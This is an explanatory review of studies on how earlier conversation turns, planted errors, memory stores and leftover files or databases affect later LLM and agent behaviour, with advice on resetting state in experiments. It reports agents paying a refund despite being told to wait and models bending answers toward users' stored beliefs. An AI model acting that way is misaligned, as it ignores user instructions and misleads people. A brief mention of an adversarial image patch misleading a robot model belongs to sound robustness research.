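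In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler that had replaced its earlier messages, calling it "unrelated garbage text". Text that a researcher considers neutral can look very strange in place of a model's own reply, and the model may respond to that strangeness.

Huang and colleagues left out the model's replies on 103 maths problems that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces, and accuracy partly recovered. This supports the view that early guesses cause some, but not all, of the drop in accuracy.

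### Planting the errors on purpose

Researchers can also write the model's earlier replies themselves and choose exactly how many are wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The prompt assigned a number to each word in a list. In every turn, the user named a word and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

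A history in which every earlier total is correct shows the effect of length alone. If accuracy at the same turn falls further as the share of wrong totals rises, the errors are responsible for the further drop. Sinha and colleagues scored whether the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Their measure therefore counts only new mistakes, and would not count carrying on from a wrong number, as the models in Serval's ledger did.

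Length and earlier errors both lowered accuracy. At turn 100, accuracy was lower than at the start even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the researchers added errors to that history. Length alone had little effect on very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still made more mistakes when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a transcript full of errors is likely to continue with more.

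By contrast, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The wrong answers were still in the context, so this is good evidence that the models resist that kind of disturbance.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may have weakened the model's habit of continuing a pattern. Or the model may have worked out each turn afresh because the software removed its earlier reasoning from the history. In the reasoning they read, the model did not refer back to its earlier answers. If the second explanation is right, the result is partly an effect of context management. A researcher could test this by leaving the old reasoning in.

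Other attempts to remove the effect gave mixed results:

- Asking models to check their earlier answers helped Gemma models at first. But the checks used up the context window, and accuracy then collapsed sooner.
- Keeping only the most recent turns helped Gemma3 12B. The newest total is all that this task requires, so the model lost nothing useful.
- Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not prevent the effect. When the researchers removed that reasoning from earlier replies, the models stopped reasoning altogether, apparently copying the short replies they now saw.

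Reasoning did not help in the split tasks of Laban and colleagues, where the performance of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell about as much as that of the other models. The content of the replies may explain the difference from the running-total task, where an earlier reply is a single number that the model can ignore. The reasoning models' replies in the split tasks were about a third longer than the other models' replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which a model can later mistake for the user's requirements.

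### Repeating one wrong answer

Sinha and colleagues varied the share of errors, while *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) planted the same wrong answer in several earlier turns, as if the model had given it each time. For three small open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one planted answer and by 24% to 62% after five.

Adding planted answers also makes the conversation longer, and the study has no neutral history of the same length for comparison. But the wrong answers suggest that copying is the main cause. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, a model that chose its wrong answers at random would pick the planted one in a third of its errors. After five planted replies, the seven open models tested picked it in 65% to 94% of their errors, and after ten, in 75% to 99%. The researchers chose the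 planted option at random, so it was often not a mistake the model would have made by itself.

Nam and colleagues also put the same content in the user's message, which gives a rough comparison of the two sources. The figures are averages across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test | Planted as the model's earlier reply | Planted as the user's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning, fall in accuracy | 37% | 39% |
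| Programming, fall in accuracy | 36% | 45% |
| Controversial claims, answers that switched sides | 28% | 18% |

On the controversial claims, fewer than 5% of answers went against a model's usual side when the prompt contained no opinion. The models moved further towards an opinion planted in their own earlier replies than towards the user's. On the other two tests, the user's suggestion did slightly more harm than the planted replies. There is therefore no sign that models are generally influenced more by their own words. The comparison is also inexact, because the user's suggestion was in the newest message and the planted replies were in earlier turns.

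Training can reduce the problem. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small models on prompts that contained planted errors, and accuracy after such errors was 43% to 60% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The trained models were not necessarily better at correcting themselves over a series of real attempts. The researchers explain that this is a different skill, because a model correcting its own mistake may have to solve a problem it could not solve at first.

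### Distress that feeds on itself

Emotional language gives the clearest example of user messages and model replies having a combined effect. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) gave models number puzzles with no solution and had the user reject every answer with messages such as "No, that's not right". Another model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration or despair. The scores describe the wording of the replies and don't show whether the model feels anything.

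The average score for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. Its highest-scoring replies degenerated into capital letters and rows of crying emojis. The researchers then changed one part of the conversation history at a time.

| What the model saw | Average score | Replies scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections and its own replies | Rises from 1.5 to 5.5 by turn 8 | About 80% at turn 5 |
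| Rejections, with its own replies hidden | Rises from 1.7 to 3.4 | About 14% at turn 5 |
| Neutral messages such as "Continue", and its own replies | Stays near 1.7 | Almost none |
| Rejections and its own replies, all pasted into one user message | Reaches 5.7 by turn 8 | 77% at turn 8 |

Hiding the replies removed about 66 of the 80 percentage points, and replacing the rejections removed nearly all 80. These add up to far more than the whole effect because most of it requires both the rejections and the replies. The rejections make a first frustrated reply more likely, and that reply makes the next one worse. With neutral messages, the history contains hardly any frustration for later replies to build on. It would therefore be misleading to say that 80% of the distress comes from the model's own replies, even though hiding them removes about that much.

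The last row shows that the carryover can occur without the special markers around a model's replies. The pasted text still included the words "Previously you responded", so the test doesn't show what would happen if the model treated the replies as someone else's. Hiding the replies removed both the failed attempts at the puzzle and the emotional language, and either could have mattered.

Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, each with a calm version marked as better, and the share of replies scoring 5 or more across their tests fell from 35% to 0.3%. But when they gave the trained model the beginning of an extremely distressed reply and let it continue, its continuations still scored 5 or more in 38% of cases, about as often as those from the version of Gemma without any chat training. None of the models they tested this way consistently returned to calm.

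The trained model did better on this last test than Gemma had before the training, but the training was far better at preventing distress than at ending it. Measuring only how often distress appeared would have made the problem look solved. Continuing a half-written reply is a harsh test, though, because a new message from the user might make it easier for the model to change its tone.

### Whose replies should the history contain?

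Depending on the experiment, the earlier replies in the conversation come from the model being tested, another model, or the researchers. This choice can change the result even when nobody plants an error.

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply except the last and another model write the last one. They compared the result with a conversation in which the second model wrote every reply. With nine models, there are 72 ordered pairs.

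On a test in which the user adds new rules for the answer in each of three turns, switching changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points. On questions about a passage of text, it changed the score by up to about 4 points in either direction, even though the passage was in the context throughout. The change was statistically significant in 18 pairs on the first test and 16 on the second, while chance alone would produce three or four.

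Many of the changes were improvements. GPT-5-nano did 13 points better on the rules test after replies by Claude Sonnet 4.5 than after its own, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did about 8 points worse after replies by GPT-5-nano. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better after replies by any of the other models than after its own. Some of the gain may come from the first model's work, because the score depends partly on how well the early replies followed the rules.

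Khraishi and colleagues gave each model one score for how much its histories influenced other models and another for how much it responded to histories written by others. The sum of the writer's influence score and the reader's response score explained about 70% of the variation between pairs. A recovery study that uses histories written by other models would therefore make some models look better and others worse. Its baseline needs to be an undisturbed conversation with replies by the same writer.

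Borrowed histories are useful for comparing models because every model gets the same text. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) built conversations of up to eight turns in which an older GPT-4 model had written all the earlier replies. The last request made sense by itself, so each model answered it both with and without the history, and a judge compared the two answers. A win rate of 50% would mean that the history made no difference.

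Most models did worse with the history. GPT-5 Chat won 40.2% of the comparisons, GPT-5.2 won 47.6% and Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, won 34.0%. Qwen 3 8B did slightly better with the history, winning 53.2%. None of the conversations contained a deliberate disturbance, so a recovery study with a fresh chat as its baseline would have counted these losses as carryover.

Graf and colleagues also replaced the GPT-4 replies with weaker ones from GPT-3.5. For six versions of a small Olmo model, no score changed by more than 2 points. The source of the history mattered much less here than in the experiment by Khraishi and colleagues, perhaps because the last request didn't depend on the earlier replies.

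Each kind of history suits a different question:

| Earlier replies | Question they can answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | How does this model behave after a disturbance in normal use? | A model that makes more mistakes also faces a worse history |
| The model's own, edited and replayed | How much of the effect in these conversations came through the replies? | Users might have written different messages after the edited replies |
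| Borrowed from another model | Which model copes best with the same history? | The tested model never faces its own mistakes |
| Scripted by the researchers | What does one kind of reply do, and how much does each repetition add? | The model might never write such a reply |

A researcher could start with the model's own replies in the Canberra conversation, then fork the conversation into three versions. The percentages are invented.

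| Turn 2 | "Canberra" at turn 5 |
|---|---|
| The user insists on Sydney, and the model agrees | 60% |
| The user insists on Sydney, and a neutral reply replaces the model's agreement | 85% |
| The user writes something harmless, and the same neutral reply follows | 97% |

The model would have to regenerate turns 3 and 4 in every version, because its original reply in turn 3 gave the population of Sydney and would reintroduce the error. With these figures, 25 of the 37 points of carryover depend on the model agreeing, and the other 12 come from the user's message alone.

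## What survives when the context is cleared?

Replacing the model's reply in the Canberra conversation removes its concession about Sydney, because the concession existed only as text in the history. An agent with tools can also leave effects outside the history. Suppose the user asks it to plan a trip to Australia's capital and insists that the capital is Sydney. The agent writes "capital: Sydney" in its notes, a memory store records that the user is going to Sydney, and the agent books a hotel there. The notes, the stored memory and the booking all remain after the researchers clear the context.

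Treating the next run as a fresh start would be a mistake that could distort the results in either direction. The leftover booking might cause a wrong answer that the researchers blame on the model. It might also shrink the gap between the two groups, because any undisturbed runs that use the same computer afterwards inherit the booking too.

### Notes the agent wrote for itself

Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, asked models to work out the hidden program behind a player in games such as poker. Each model watched the player, wrote a program to imitate it, and had five rounds to improve the imitation. The score is the share of the initial difference between the two programs' moves that the model eliminated, averaged over 75 players. In one comparison, the researchers cleared the conversation history at every round.

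| Model | History cleared each round | History kept | Loss from clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.2% | 71.9% | 4.7 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.6% | 49.9% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-oss-120b | 30.8% | 33.8% | 3.0 points |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 46.1% | 47.2% | 1.1 points |

No model lost more than five points, but this doesn't show that the earlier rounds had little effect, because the agents could still read the summaries they had written in those rounds, and each round began with the latest version of the imitation program. As Rahmani and colleagues point out, the gap shows only what the full history adds to the agents' own summaries. To measure the total effect of the earlier rounds, the researchers would need another condition in which they also delete the summaries and restore the original starting program.

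In a study of disturbances, a false theory that the agent wrote down in round 2 would return in round 3 despite the reset. How much of it returns depends on the software. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) keeps one file for general knowledge and another for past events. After each reset, the prompt includes the whole knowledge file but only a one-line summary of each event. If the agent had saved "The capital is Sydney" in the knowledge file, the sentence would return word for word, but an account of the argument with the user would be reduced to one line.

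*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line coding agents and found that notes each agent had saved in a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session. Deleting the file did not completely remove a note, because the session transcript already contained a copy. A researcher who deletes the file and then resumes the old session could bring the note back.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) isolates the effect of saved files by giving an agent two separate sessions in the same sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The second session never receives the transcript of the first, so a user's claim can reach it only through a user profile, memory notes or a reusable skill, such as a script the agent wrote for later use. Skills are easy to overlook, but a travel script with Sydney as its default destination would carry the user's error into the second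 session even if the notes were empty.

### Memory stores that span sessions

Many chat products extract facts about a user from past conversations and add them to the instructions for each new one. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how such memories affect answers that should not depend on them. The researchers gave 18 models between 4 and 16 memories about an invented user, followed by a question. Some questions tested whether a memory from one part of the user's life would distort an answer about another, and others tested whether the model would change an objective answer to suit the user's stored beliefs.

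The median failure rate was 53% for unrelated memories and about 98% for stored beliefs. GPT-5.2 did best, with failure rates of 4% and 59%. Three models failed all 200 tests on stored beliefs.

These rates don't show how often memories distort answers in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a test as failed if any of three replies failed. If each reply had a 22% chance of failing, the failure rate under that rule would be 1 − 0.78³, or about 53%.

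The evidence that memories cause the failures is stronger. In the tests with unrelated memories, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when the researchers randomly swapped the memories between tests. The models still had a list of memories to read, so the content of the original memories must have caused most of the failures. Turning memory off also greatly reduced agreement with the user's beliefs, though some remained.

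Filtering the memories reduced some failures but increased others. As the researchers raised the required similarity between a memory and the question, the average failure rate fell from 50% to 0% for unrelated memories and from 88% to 14% for stored beliefs. But on questions where a memory would have helped, the failure rate rose from 20% to 97%.

A memory store can also change the information it carries between sessions. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), two agents with long-term memory sometimes stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, and they recorded between 86% and 100% of these as confirmed information or facts about the user. For example, if the agent suggested Sydney and the user ignored it, the store might still contain "user is going to Sydney". The next session would then begin with a stronger disturbance than the original.

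A store may also fail to bring the disturbance back. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, divide memory into writing, retrieving and using information. To find out which stage fails, they repeat the same questions with a perfect search of the agent's own store, and then with the relevant passages from the original history. A recovery study could use this method. If the agent answers "Canberra" with its ordinary search but "Sydney" when a perfect search supplies the stored claim, the ordinary search had missed the claim and the model had not recovered.

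### Making sure that only memory carries the fact

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, built a benchmark in which an agent needs a fact from an earlier session, or "episode". In one type of task, a user mentions an agreed refund but tells the agent not to act on it yet. In a later episode, the agent must pay the refund without being told the amount.

Before each test, a program checks that the amount appears nowhere in the later episode's text or in the starting state of its database. The check seems to have worked, since agents without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on an earlier fact, in any of the nine combinations of subject and difficulty. Agents with memory succeeded 55% to 100% of the time on the easiest tasks.

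The other safeguard came from a problem in early trials. Some agents paid the refund immediately, despite the instruction to wait. The refund was then already in the database when the later episode began, so the test recorded a success even if the agent remembered nothing. Mishra and Mishra therefore count a success only if the required change happens during the episode. Of the 9,940 episodes in their pilot, 22 began with the later task already complete, and they scored these as failures. Excluding them might be fairer, since an agent that finds the refund paid should not pay it again, but there are too few to matter much.

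A recovery experiment can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the test checks whether an agent books a hotel in Canberra after the argument about Sydney. If an earlier run has already made the booking, the test will record a recovery whatever the agent does.

The benchmark also tests what happens when a user corrects a fact in a later session. Stores that retrieve old passages by similarity of meaning often returned the outdated and current values together, and agents using them succeeded 30% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the subject. Agents using a summary that the software rewrote after every episode succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. Whether the original claim survives a retraction may therefore depend on the kind of store.

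Agents don't always use the memories they have. In 55 of the pilot episodes with updated facts, the retrieved text included the current value, but agents acted on it in only 30. In a small separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 received full transcripts of the earlier episodes and succeeded only 75% of the time. It quoted the remembered refund amounts, then declined to pay because only the user's own statements supported them. The benchmark scores this as a failure, but in a study of false claims it would be a good sign, because the model refused to rely on a claim that was in its context.

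### When the history and the world disagree

With files and databases, the agent's history can be wrong about what its actions did. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied this by separating two parts of an agent's state:

- The *history*, which they call the record, is everything the agent sees: the task, its past actions, the messages that its tools returned, and its reasoning.
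- The *world* is what those actions produced, such as database rows, saved values and files.

Nothing guarantees that the two match. If software edits a mistaken hotel booking out of the history, the hotel still has the booking.

To change an agent's history without changing its world, or the reverse, the researchers had to return to exactly the same moment many times. They stopped the agent in the middle of a task and saved both together. For each run, they restored both in a new process, made one edit, and let a model continue. This is like forking a conversation, except that the fork also copies the world, so that no run inherits the previous run's changes.

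The method was tested on 200 saved states from one benchmark and 20 from the other. For each state, a fixed script ran in five restored copies and in the live original. All six runs had to end with the same final state and score, and they did for every saved state.

In the first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from 319 saved moments at which an agent had already entered a wrong value. They continued from each moment with four versions of the history, while the environment stayed the same. Pakhomov and colleagues looked at the next two or three squares that needed work, usually including the wrong one, and measured recovery as the share that ended up correct.

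| History that the model received | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake visible | 50.1% |
| Original plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Original plus a truthful note giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 percentage points over a neutral note of the same length (95% interval 12.5 to 18.0). Rewriting the history lowered recovery by 6.4 points compared with leaving the mistake visible (4.0 to 8.9). Both edits put the same correct value in the context, so access to the answer alone can't explain the results.

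One likely reason is that the rewritten history hid the need for a repair. That can't be the whole explanation, because 4.1 of the 6.4 points came from squares the researchers had not rewritten, and they don't know why. Most of the note's benefit was also limited to the square it named, which accounted for 11.6 of the 15.2 points. In a separate test, a note that identified the mistake without giving the correct value made no clear difference. Much as with the trusted evidence in Shnaidman's experiment, most of the benefit came from supplying the answer.

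A follow-up experiment used the same saved moments and corrected the wrong value in half of the conditions. For Claude Sonnet 5, rewriting the history did no clear harm once the world matched the rewritten version. For GPT-5.5, rewriting still lowered performance by 5.5 points, almost as much as the 6.0-point drop with the error in place. The mismatch between history and world therefore seems to explain the harm for Claude Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.5.

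The second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps backed by a database. In 65 tasks, the researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed the database, for example by creating a draft email. They then independently varied whether the history contained a success or failure message and whether the database included the change. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the whole task.

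| Message in the history | Change absent from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A success message lowered task success by 17 points when the change was absent and raised it by 10 when the change was present, a difference of about 27 points (97.5% interval 14 to 42). The two conditions in which the message was true differed by only 3.5 points, so whether the message was true mattered far more than whether it reported success.

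The models responded to the database as well as the message. After a success message, they repeated the request in 53% of runs when the change was absent and in 10% when it was present. In the 40 tasks where the original step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. In the travel example, this could leave the user with two hotel bookings.

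The wording of the messages may account for part of the effect, because the failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success message only confirmed the action. But the effect was fairly general across the eight models tested, which came from four companies. Six showed it at the study's stricter statistical standard, and all but GPT-4o mini showed it at the usual one.

Pakhomov and colleagues created the mismatches in AppWorld, so the experiment doesn't show how often mismatches occur on their own. But undetected errors were common in the runs that supplied the grid tasks. Agents declared 1,074 of those tasks finished, and in 393 of them the grid contained a wrong value that a tool message had confirmed as saved.

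Neither experiment cleared the history completely. But the results suggest that a reset could make matters worse when the error also persists outside the context, because the history may be the agent's best evidence of what needs repair. A researcher who reads only the agent's replies could miss this, since the replies may stop mentioning the error.

### A robot whose position carries the effect

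The effect of a disturbance can last even when the model keeps no record of it. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a simulated robot arm. The model chooses each short batch of movements from the current camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction. An earlier image can therefore affect later choices only by altering the arm's movements, and so where the arm and the objects end up.

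The disturbance was a patch designed to mislead the model, covering 5% of each camera image. The researchers removed it partway through a task and let the same model continue with clean images. They compared the result with a branch that had never contained the patch and had the same number of steps left. The table shows how often the model completed the longer of two sets of tasks, depending on when the clean images returned.

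| Disturbance before the clean images returned | When the patch first took effect | Five batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading patch | 77.9% | 36.2% |
| Random patch | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| Movement errors of the same size, in random directions | 97.4% | 89.9% |
| Movement errors of the same size, all in one direction | 92.2% | 87.0% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Five batches take only two seconds. The visual disturbance was completely gone in every branch, but the robot recovered in just over a third of cases after the misleading patch. Equally large movement errors did much less harm, so the size of the errors can't explain the difference.

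The 100% in the last row covers only the episodes that the researchers could compare across all branches, 69 of them at the later point. Without a patch, the robot completed 91% of all episodes. Every failure after the patch was removed happened because the robot ran out of steps, and no object had left the work area, so the robot might have finished some of the tasks with more time.

Loading the simulator's standard saved state did not fully restore it, because that state left out the gripper's current command, the camera image at the moment of saving and some scene settings. The missing scene settings alone could change a pixel's brightness by up to 198 on a scale of 255. Wu and colleagues used a saved state only if replaying it reproduced the original movements, stopping point and outcome.

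### What a fresh run has to restore

Agent software often restores less than its users might expect. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that some tools undo changes to files but leave running programs as they were, so the two no longer match. *Planarian* (2026) presents a system that saves and restores local files, running programs and affected remote services together. But *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of agent checkpoints, found that these checkpoints do not restore external state or lasting effects.

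A complete phone reset takes several minutes, so the software in *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) normally returns to the home screen between tasks instead. Changes to files and the clipboard can carry over, and even a complete reset can't undo a social media post.

Researchers sometimes keep part of the old state on purpose. *SWE-Residual* (2026) starts coding agents on machines as an earlier agent left them, but without the earlier conversation, to test the effect of the machine's leftover state. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) instead starts the final test for Minecraft agents in a prescribed world, and the agent brings only what the test allows it to save, such as something it has learned. A pickaxe left over from an earlier task would make the test easier, but if the agent has to make a new one, its success is evidence about what it retained.

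The personal assistant tasks in *No Reset* start from whatever the previous task left behind, including the effects of mistakes, while the programming tasks each start from the original version of the code. Bad edits from earlier programming tasks are therefore unlikely to explain why DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse in a continuing session.

A fresh run should start from the state just before the disturbance, which may not be empty. If the user already had ten ordinary memories, deleting them all would create a new difference from the baseline. Researchers can check the restoration by replaying a fixed series of actions from two restored copies and comparing the final states. The checklist below lists what they need to restore or reset.

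| What to restore or reset | Reason |
|---|---|
| The conversation, including any summary, server-side history and saved transcript | Resuming an old session can bring back notes that the researchers deleted elsewhere |
| The agent's notes, for both the project and the user | The software may load them into every new session |
| Saved skills and scripts | They can repeat a false assumption that no longer appears in the notes |
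| The memory store, returned to its earlier contents | It can reintroduce a claim, sometimes as a confirmed fact, and emptying it would also remove useful memories |
| Files, databases and the clipboard | They can contain the effects of an error that the history no longer mentions |
| Running programs and their variables | Restoring files alone leaves them out of step |
| Remote accounts and services, with a separate test account for each run where possible | Resetting the local computer can't cancel a booking or remove a post |
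| For a robot, the positions of all objects, controller commands, latest camera images and scene settings | A missing value can change the next movement before the experiment begins |
| Any simulated user or attacker that has its own memory | It may write a different next message because of an earlier run |
| The condition that counts as success, which must be false at the start | Otherwise, work from an earlier run can pass for recovery |
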